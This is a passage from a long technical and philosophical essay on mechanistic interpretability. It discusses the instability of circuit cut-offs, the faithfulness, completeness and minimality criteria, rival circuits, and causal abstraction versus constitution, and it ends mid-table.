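A cut-off is only useful if effects stay on the same side of it when the experiment is repeated. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small on many prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the size of the mean, a coefficient of variation of 0.5. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the size of the mean.

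Averaging over n prompts divides the standard deviation by √n, so variation between prompts doesn't by itself make the average unreliable. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Over 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.11 / √100 = 0.011. With a cut-off of 0.20, the edge would be in the circuit for about 97% of such samples. If the standard deviation were as large as the mean, this would fall to about 82%, and an edge with a mean of exactly 0.20 would be in the circuit only half the time. A circuit will therefore change a good deal between samples if many edges have effects near the cut-off, even when its strongest edges are reliably included.

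Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how much circuits change. The index is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they repeatedly resampled the same prompts with replacement (bootstrapping), the circuits' average overlap was 0.561, or about 72 shared edges for two circuits of 100 edges each. The average was 0.790 when they used different datasets of the same general kind, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to rewording than individual edges are to sampling. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement and the averages therefore cover different tasks.

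The choice of method had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two ways of estimating the indirect object circuit gave an overlap of 0.071, or 1/14, which is the result for circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge. Both circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on at least 69% of inputs, so the result shows that the methods can return very different circuits, but not that two circuits that both explain the behaviour well would differ this much.

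Better estimates can reduce some of the instability. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in an activation by the average gradient. CEAP, the method Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step and adds the results. If the gradient is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the activation moves from 0 to 1 entirely in the first half, integrated gradients give 1 × 1 = 1, while CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from integrated gradients.

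*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much greater stability for circuits in image classifiers. Its procedure combines results from 1,000 copies of a dataset, each with random deletions. Across 40 random seeds and 100 image classes, the circuits' average overlap was 0.973. But a different seed changes only the deletions, so this shows that the averaging is repeatable, not that a newly collected dataset would give the same circuit.

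Better estimates can't remove variation that arises because the model processes different inputs differently. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This need not conflict with the figure of 0.799 for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before choosing edges. An edge can have a moderate average effect because it has a large effect in one template and almost none in another. Researchers should therefore calculate effects for each template separately before applying a cut-off to the average.

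Faithfulness is also unstable on single prompts. For one sentence, the distance |1 − f| was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 for a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues trace such extreme scores mainly to the denominator, which is the change in the full model's behaviour between the normal and altered inputs. If that change is only 0.01, a circuit whose behaviour differs from the full model's by 0.2 has a distance of 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. The same difference would give a distance of 0.1 if the change were 2. Reporting the undivided difference alongside the ratio shows when a small denominator has inflated the score.

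### Whether relevance itself comes in degrees

Suppose a researcher has measured head 5's effect enough times to leave no serious doubt that it is 0.1. The researcher still has to decide whether an effect of that size is large enough to list the head, and more evidence would not settle that.

If constitutive relevance is all or nothing, as Craver's conditions suggest, head 5 is relevant because changing it changes the behaviour. Only our evidence for its relevance comes in degrees, and testing more prompts can improve that evidence. On this view, a cut-off can protect against sampling error, but a researcher who omits head 5 omits a real constituent to keep the list short.

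Alternatively, membership in a mechanism could be a matter of degree. A related idea, from the economist Herbert Simon, is that the parts of a system interact more strongly with one another than with their surroundings. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, objects that strength is hard to compare and that any threshold seems to depend on researchers' practical aims. She adds, following Craver, that strength alone cannot exclude background conditions. In the four-part network, zeroing S has as large an effect as zeroing any component can have.

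It might follow that scientists draw the boundaries of mechanisms rather than discover them, as William Bechtel argued in 2015. Kaiser replies that if mechanisms had no real boundaries, nothing would determine what belongs to a mechanism, and the world would seem to contain only loose entities and activities. A realist can also agree with Craver that the boundary is objective once scientists have specified the phenomenon.

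This reply works for networks only if the specification includes a tolerance. Suppose the behaviour is a logit difference of at least 2.6 in the six-head example. With the other heads running normally, removing head 3 leaves 2.5, which is too low, but removing head 4 leaves 2.7. If we require at least 2.8 instead, head 4 matters too. The boundary is objective in each case, but the researcher still chooses a cut-off when describing the behaviour instead of when listing the heads.

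An effect's size also depends on how one divides the network into components. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines cutting a neuron into four large chunks, each changing the state of the next. These quarter-neurons make a poor explanation, but one can manipulate them to change other things, so they pass the usual test for real parts. If parts must also have stable properties, a low standard of stability still admits the quarter-neurons, while the highest would leave only the basic particles of physics. Requiring parts to be as stable as the behaviour they explain would, she argues, also admit many arbitrary pieces.

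Cut-offs for effects face the same difficulty. Head 3, with an effect of 0.5, passes a cut-off of 0.4. If we divide it into two halves that contribute 0.25 each, neither half passes, although the network has not changed. A cut-off is therefore meaningless until the researcher states the size of the components, and researchers should not use the same number for heads and neurons.

Effect size leaves out specificity, a notion from Woodward's later work. A cause is specific to the extent that its different values produce different values of the effect. Suppose one component determines which of ten names a model gives, and another only switches the answer on or off. Ablating either could lower the logit difference by the same amount, but the first has far more specific influence. This gives a reason to treat switches like S differently from components that carry the answer.

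Proportionality requires a description of a cause to include what makes a difference to the effect and leave out what doesn't. If a head carries both the repeated name and the language of the sentence, and only the name affects the output, "the head" is too broad a description. A description that picks out only one of several neurons that jointly carry the name is too narrow. But Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory places too few limits on the choice of variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or favours ones that are too high-level. Proportionality also doesn't set a minimum effect size.

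In a transformer, the all-or-nothing view is consistent but not very informative, because almost every component qualifies as part of the circuit. It is more useful to say that components contribute to different degrees and to treat the cut-off for membership as a decision about what to report.

If relevance is all or nothing, a published circuit lists the components whose effects exceed a stated size, and the researcher can't call the others irrelevant. The researcher should mainly report how often each listed component stays in the circuit when the prompts are resampled. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. If relevance comes in degrees, the researcher should report each component's effect with its sign, and show how faithfulness changes with circuit size. Two researchers who publish circuits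 of 20 and 40 heads may then agree completely about the model.

A report can give both a head's effect size and the share of resamples in which it passes the cut-off, as long as it doesn't combine the two. A head with an effect of 0.1 that passes in every resample makes a small but well-established contribution. If another head has an average effect of 0.5 but passes in only half of the resamples, its contribution is uncertain, and the researcher should test it on more prompts before deciding whether to list it.

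## Checking the finished circuit against the full model and against rival circuits

After compiling a list of components, a researcher has to test it as a set, because components tested one at a time can still form a bad circuit. GPT-2 small can still do the indirect object task when any one MLP layer after the first is removed, but when Wang and colleagues removed all eleven together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1. Someone who excluded every component with little effect of its own would have excluded all eleven. A list can also contain components that contribute nothing once the others are present.

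### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a whole circuit. Let M be the full model and Q the circuit. F(Q) is the average logit difference when everything outside Q is ablated, and Q∖K is the circuit without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(Q)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(Q∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K ⊆ Q.
- Minimality: for every component v in Q, there is some K ⊆ Q∖{v} for which |F(Q∖K) − F(Q∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

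A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike when both are damaged in the same way. It is minimal if each of its components affects its behavior when some set of the other components has been removed.

The four-part network, Y = S × max(A, B), shows what each criterion adds. If we use zero ablation, so that S counts, six of the 16 possible sets of components reproduce the network's output exactly:

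| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, S} or {B, S} | yes | no | yes |
| {A, C, S} or {B, C, S} | yes | no | no |
| {A, B, C, S} | yes | yes | no |
| {A, B, S} | yes | yes | yes |

The circuit {A, S} is incomplete because removing A from it lowers the output to 0, while removing A from the full network leaves the output at 1. For the same reason, a complete circuit has to include silent backups for its members. Without them, the full model would outperform the circuit when those members are removed from both. {A, B, S} is minimal because A and B each matter once the other is removed.

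The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, coming within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. Completeness must hold for every set K, so a single bad set refutes it. Checking it fully would require about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences between the circuit and the model. But sets built greedily, one head at a time, gave differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One of these sets contained two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret such mixtures, and they acknowledge that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

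A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so it was more faithful than the larger circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large differences from the model for both circuits.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, in which Wang and colleagues counted a change of 1% of the model's logit difference as enough. Some barely passed, such as backup head 11.9, whose removal lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41 once the other name movers and the negative heads were gone. Name Mover Head 9.6 passed even though removing it after the other two Name Mover Heads raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, because the score ignores the sign of the change.

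The criteria have a gap when effects simply add up. In the earlier example, six heads contributed 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.9. Removing K then lowers the scores of the circuit and the model by the same amount, so

F(Q∖K) − F(M∖K) = F(Q) − F(M)

for every K, and completeness adds nothing to faithfulness. Heads 1 and 2, which together match the full model's 3.0, therefore meet all three criteria, and so does the set of all six heads.

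### Minimality as non-redundancy

The minimality test has the same form as non-redundancy in the regularity theories. A component v is non-redundant if some combination Φ that includes v is enough for the phenomenon, but Φ without v is not. If we write Φ = Q∖K, this is the comparison between Q∖K and Q∖(K ∪ {v}) in Wang and colleagues' test. For component A, K = {B} leaves Φ = {A, S}, one of the two minimally sufficient conditions we found earlier.

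Φ need not be minimal. If adding components never makes a sufficient set insufficient, we can delete members of Φ one by one, keeping it sufficient, until any further deletion would make it insufficient. We never delete v, because no part of Φ is sufficient without it, so the result is a minimally sufficient condition that contains v.

However, the regularity theories require Φ to be sufficient, while Wang and colleagues require only that the score change. Head 11.9 changed the score in a remnant of the circuit with a logit difference of 0.45, about an eighth of the full model's. That remnant hardly performs the task, so the result doesn't show that the head is a non-redundant part of anything sufficient for the task. A stricter test would count only sets K for which F(Q∖K) stays close to F(M).

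### Comparing circuits with random ones

It is hard to judge a faithfulness score without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned similar criteria into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the inputs. The null hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1, where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's on the same input.
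- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge of a randomly added path does, in at least 90% of comparisons.

They tested six published circuits. Programmers had compiled two of these into transformers, so the correct circuits were known, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences failed only the equivalence test, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect object circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 small circuit for naming a year later than a given one.

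These failures are less serious than they look. The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, so a circuit that scores 0.01 too low on every input fails, while one that scores 3 too high on half of the inputs and 3 too low on the rest passes. The minimality test removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so in the four-part network it would classify both A and B as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues included backups on purpose, so their circuit would probably have trouble with this test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the edges in the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness.

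Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence. A circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, which may just mean that there were too few data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often circuits pass for this reason.

They also compared circuits with random ones and found that the indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. This test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a task needs 20 particular edges, and each has a 90% chance of being in a random circuit, the random circuit includes all 20 only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that the circuit contains edges the task needs, but not that it contains only those.

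### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Circuits are easier to check in a model with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two completions. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

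The search keeps only circuits that reach the target loss, so their sufficiency is not an independent finding. Gao and colleagues tested necessity separately by ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running, and performance on the tasks dropped severely. If the rest of the model can't do the task, no rival lies entirely outside the circuit, unless other components were interfering with that rival. Rivals that share some of the circuit's nodes are still possible.

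One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Another circuit tells nested lists from flat ones by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the full model made them. This is better evidence than more ablations on the original task, because the prediction concerned inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

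But Gao and colleagues also edited this circuit by hand, in a few places deleting nodes that seemed redundant and scaling up the remaining ones to compensate. The resulting diagram is easier to understand but leaves out components that contribute to the model's computation. They also warn that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability.

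### How many circuits can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was deleted. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of over 45,000 interpretations. Starting from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to groups of neurons so that the algorithm and the network responded alike to interventions.

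As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

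Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. One could accept this and require only that an explanation help predict and control the network. If uniqueness matters, the field needs stricter criteria, and they doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough. They also consider that no evidence may be able to decide between rival explanations, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions.

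However, their count required circuits only to be faithful. In the four-part network, six circuits are faithful, but only one of them is also complete and minimal. Many of the 85 XOR circuits may likewise be versions of one another with parts missing or unnecessary parts added.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 by penalising each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups, because they exist side by side in normal operation. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one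 of many valid realisations of a task, not *the* mechanism.

A small overlap between circuits can still be important. In 20 circuits found this way, only 11 edges were common to all, but this shared core alone produced the right name over 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues reduced the core to three edges with 86.7% accuracy. When they excluded these three edges, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, although they did find good circuits for each of the two orders of names separately. Whether the core is indispensable therefore depends on how one specifies the phenomenon.

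The three-edge circuit also shows that a circuit's accuracy in isolation can prove little about how the intact model works. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally make the right answer less likely. With its queries and keys cut off, it probably attends to all positions about equally. "John" appears twice, so the head would then suppress "John" more than "Mary", and the circuit would correctly output "Mary". Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but if it is correct, the circuit solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

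Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Giving the 12 neurons their activations from the first step, whose answer is "Simba", made the models prefer "Simba" in most cases. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

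Simple addition could explain much of this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the answer by one logit. If the original margin is 4.5, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The separate subsets would then be parts of one mechanism to which all 12 neurons contribute, rather than rival mechanisms.

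### What several passing circuits mean for membership

If a head is in one passing circuit but not another, one can say that it belongs only relative to a chosen circuit. This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion and is accurate as a report of what a search found, but it makes membership depend on the search. In the four-part network, a researcher who happened to find {A, S} would exclude B, although B does exactly what A does.

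The regularity theories suggest that a component belongs if it is in at least one minimal circuit. This rule includes A, B and S, whichever circuit the researcher finds first. Requiring a component to be in every minimal circuit would leave only S, the one component that carries no information about the input. But nobody can list all the minimal circuits in a language model. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits together contained 7,382 edges, about 23% of the model, and the total was still growing with each new circuit. These circuits were not strictly minimal, so some of the edges may be superfluous, but the first rule could still include a large part of the network.

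Others may blame the tests, and there is good evidence for this. Chen and colleagues' accuracy measure requires only that the circuit score the right name above the other name, not that it match the model's logit difference. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the researchers trained them to choose the right name, and by 34.0% when they trained them to match all of the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching all the predictions keeps edges unrelated to the task, which may explain part of the increase. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that circuits made of whole components passed tests of necessity even though removing them damaged other tasks just as much.

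A strict enough test would guarantee a unique answer. Let F(X) be the score when we keep only the components in X, and require that

F(X) = F(X ∩ Q) for every set of components X.

Removing a component outside Q therefore never changes the score, whatever else we remove. So Q must contain every component v whose removal changes the score for some X. The set of all such components passes the test, which makes it the unique smallest circuit. It is {A, B, S} in the four-part network and all six heads in the additive example. The circuit made up of only heads 1 and 2 no longer passes, because removing head 6 alone raises the score from 3.0 to 3.9.

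In a transformer, though, the unique circuit would be nearly the whole model, because few effects are exactly 0. Allowing small differences from the full model makes the circuit smaller, but more than one circuit can again qualify. If two heads each add 0.1 and we tolerate a difference of 0.15, we can omit either one but not both. Some non-uniqueness therefore comes from wanting a small circuit, and better tests won't remove it.

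Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two models solve a task in the same way. They generate variants of each model and compare their internal representations. On indirect object identification, their measure of agreement averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. The method still depends partly on judgments of circuit membership, because they created the variants by altering components that earlier researchers had placed outside the circuit.

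For a single model, the most useful next step is to search for a rival circuit while penalising overlap with the first. If the search finds one, the researcher can remove the part unique to each circuit from the full model, first separately and then together. If only removing both destroys the behaviour, the two parts are alternative routes, like A and B, and both belong in the circuit. If removing both leaves the behaviour intact, the model doesn't need either part, and passing the original tests was not enough to show that they belong.

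## What a passed test shows: causation, constitution or abstraction

Suppose an attention head has passed every test so far. Its output changes with the input, noising it weakens the behaviour, denoising it restores the behaviour, and a search for rival circuits has found none that works without it. Every experiment overwrote some numbers in the network and measured others, so the results seem to show only that some numbers cause others. The researcher wants to conclude that the head belongs to the circuit, which in Craver's terms means that it is constitutively relevant to what the whole does. Whether patching can show this depends on what constitution is.

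### Constitution as causal mediation

Craver and colleagues hold that a part is constitutively relevant because of its causal betweenness, its place among the steps by which the input produces the output. In their view, matched interlevel experiments are only a way to find out that the part is relevant.

This view fits interpretability research well, because many researchers already describe patching as causal mediation analysis. If a component only has to lie between the input and the output to be a constituent, then a head that passes the recording, noising and denoising tests is a constituent, and researchers have been testing constitution without using the word.

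The best argument for the view is that constitution does not seem to involve anything more. If we followed a forward pass from the tokens to the logits and listed every step that carries the difference between "Mary" and "John", it would be hard to think of a further fact that made some of these steps part of producing the answer and others not.

Applied strictly, however, the view excludes standing conditions, including the bicycle's bottom bracket, which Craver and colleagues count as a constituent. They would have to either stop counting it as one or give up the claim that constitution is simply mediation.

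### Causal mediation with nothing left over

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that matched interlevel experiments establish causal mediation, but denies that anything constitutive remains. In her view, the new criterion removes the incoherence in Craver's original test by giving up what made constitution distinctive, since it relates earlier events to later ones rather than a whole to its parts. Baumgartner and Casini object to the criterion on similar grounds but, unlike Şerban, want to restore a non-causal relation.

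Şerban's main case is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. When a stimulus raises the voltage across the cell's membrane, channels open, sodium ions flow in and the voltage rises further. An experimenter can record the channels opening, or block them and prevent the pulse. Şerban argues that experiments on the action potential that meet the formal requirements of matched interlevel experiments consistently establish causal mediation, and that they can be interpreted without the idea of constitution.

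She considers several ways to defend a separate category of constitution, such as distinguishing two types of constitution, claiming that constitutive explanations have a value of their own, or appealing to the levels of a mechanism. She concludes that none of these works once constitution has been identified with causal betweenness. She does not think this weakens mechanistic explanation, whose power comes from good methods for investigating complicated causal structures at several scales.

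One could fairly defend the word "constituent" by replying that identifying a thing does not abolish it, just as chemists who identified water with H₂O did not show that there is no water. But on this defence, a researcher who writes "constituent" claims no more than one who writes "mediator". Readers may take "constituent" to mean more, for example that the experiments discovered a relation between levels, so "mediator" is the safer word for what the experiments found.

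### High-level variables and the activations that realise them

Researchers usually want to claim more than that a head affects the logits. They want to say that the network identifies the repeated name and that certain activations perform this step. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) states the conditions under which such a claim is true. Its theory suggests that constitution could also hold between an abstract variable and the activations that realise it.

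The theory compares two causal models. The low-level model, L, is the network, with a variable for every activation. The high-level model, H, is a simple algorithm with a few variables. An alignment connects them:

1. Each high-level variable has its own non-empty set of low-level variables. The sets do not overlap, and the alignment ignores any low-level variable that is in none of them.
2. For each high-level variable, a function π turns the values of its set into a value of that variable.

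Together, the functions π give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω translates. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

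Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) identify with activation patching in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The researchers take a set of activations from a run on one input, the source, and patch it into a run on another, the base. They make the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues treat causal mediation as a special case of abstraction, in which the high-level model is a chain of three variables.

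The four-part network has such a chain, x → M → Y, with M = x and Y = M. M stands for "the signal is on". To find out which components realise M, we can try several sets with every combination of base and source:

| Set aligned with M | Base 0, source 0 | Base 0, source 1 | Base 1, source 0 | Base 1, source 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
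| {C} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/4 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/4 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/4 |

A and B together realise M, and neither does so alone. C has no influence on the output but still scores 2/4, because the outputs always agree when the base and source are the same. An accuracy score therefore means little without the score of an irrelevant component for comparison. {A, B, C} also has full accuracy, even though C is as irrelevant as the windshield in Krickel's objection to the fat-handedness criterion, so a researcher should look for the smallest set with full accuracy. Adding S, which never varies, would not change any of these scores.

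A high-level variable can also have a meaning that no single neuron has. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that takes four inputs and decides whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two, where the possible relations are "same" and "different". The algorithm has two intermediate variables. P is 1 if x₁ = x₂, Q is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and the answer is "yes" if P = Q. The network's first layer has four neurons:

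h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If d = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₃ + h₄, the rest of the network computes

y = ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99 × (d + e))

and the answer is "yes" when y is 0. P corresponds to the pair {h₁, h₂}, and π gives it the value 1 when h₁ = h₂. Neither neuron is enough, because each detects a difference in only one direction.

Let the base be (0, 0, 0, 1), so only the first two inputs match. Then d = 0, e = 1 and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Copying these values into the base run makes d = 1 and y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, which means "yes". In the algorithm, P changes from 1 to 0 while Q stays at 0, so P = Q and the answer is also "yes".

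### Changing a variable by changing its realisers

In this experiment, the only way to change P was to change h₁ and h₂, because setting P in the network means giving h₁ and h₂ new values. The interchange intervention tests whether P, defined in this way, has the effects that the algorithm gives it. It does not test whether P affects h₁. P is a variable in the algorithm and h₁ is a variable in the network, so the two never appear in the same causal graph and no arrow could run between them. Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection to CR2, the top-down half of Craver's test, therefore does not apply here. They objected to testing whether a whole affects its part when the whole can be changed only by changing its parts.

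Woodward's 2022 proposal treated upper-level variables similarly, but its weakness was that an experimenter had to know the constituents in advance. An alignment doesn't require this knowledge, because it is a guess that an experiment can refute, as the results in the table refuted {A}.

The relation between P and its two neurons has two of the features philosophers wanted from constitution, since it is not causal and P cannot change unless h₁ or h₂ does, as supervenience requires. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard use it to explain what it is to *implement* a computation. Calling it constitution goes beyond their claim, and it is not quite the relation Craver had in mind. He asked how a part is related to the behaviour of the whole, whereas an alignment relates activations to one variable in a description of how that behaviour comes about.

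### Whether any network fits any algorithm

Neurons in trained networks seldom divide into groups that match an algorithm's variables. Researchers found no such groups in a network trained on the same-or-different task, but they did find a match after rotating the activations into new coordinates. A distributed interchange intervention therefore rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by training.

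Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this becomes trivial if any reversible translation is allowed. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
2. Every layer's activations differ for any two different inputs.
3. In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
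5. The network solves the task.

Given these conditions, *every* algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. Roughly, this is because the translation can work like a lookup table. The second condition lets it treat each combination of base and source separately, and the third lets it map each combination to an activation that produces the required output.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that flexible translations can succeed even without the last condition. For indirect object identification, they used an algorithm that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible translation, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear translations followed the model's progress during training more closely than flexible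 ones did. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Sun and Toneva allow only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also give false positives. In their hypothetical example, a neuron added to a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections. An alignment can give a false positive by combining this neuron with a direction that does control whether the next verb is singular or plural.

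Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the first coordinate be the useless gender neuron and the second the direction that controls the verb, with negative values for singular. A sentence about one man gives (−3, −1), and the same sentence about one woman gives (3, −1). The difference between them is (6, 0). If we patch only the direction that combines the two coordinates equally, half of this difference goes to each coordinate:

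(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The verb becomes plural, as if the model made verbs agree with gender. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such features in pretrained models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The direction that changes the output is one the model normally uses, unlike Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway. The comparison Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend would still give a warning in this example, since patching the whole state gives (3, −1) and leaves the verb singular.

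Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the translation is contrived, because a researcher can still use the translation to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, so not every such implementation is a good explanation. Contrived translations are likely to fail at this, as Sutter and colleagues' alignment did on sentences with names it had not been trained on. Alignments did generalise to other held-out data, however, so the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way to expose a contrived translation.

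The triviality theorem weakens claims about whole heads much less, because patching a head's entire output involves no learned translation that could be contrived. It does cast doubt on the further claim that the head's output stands for a particular variable.

### Philosophers on mechanistic interpretability

Like Millière and Buckner, most philosophers who write about interpretability describe its aim as mechanistic explanation. Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that the field ultimately seeks to explain how phenomena arise from organised causal interactions among parts, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues follow them in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this aim part of their definition of the field. They require its explanations to trace causes step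 by step and to be open to refutation. The explanations must also be about the network itself, not the larger system around it, and refer, roughly, to things that really exist.

These claims are about what kind of explanation researchers want. They do not imply that patching tests constitutive relevance, and one could accept all of them and still agree with Şerban that the experiments establish only mediation.

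Williams and colleagues come closest to the question of membership when they discuss how to divide a network into parts. They draw on Craver's work on levels but do not apply his test. They reject the idea of a single true decomposition and would judge each one by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, a membership claim is always relative to a chosen set of candidate components. A head could be a mediator in one description of a network while a direction spread over several heads is a mediator in another, and the two claims would not conflict.

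They also distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal activity that carries information, and its content, which is what the information is about. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. Patching a head identifies a possible vehicle, but establishing the content takes other experiments.

### Wording a membership claim

A researcher can avoid most of these disputes by claiming only what the experiments tested:

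| Result | Wording it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
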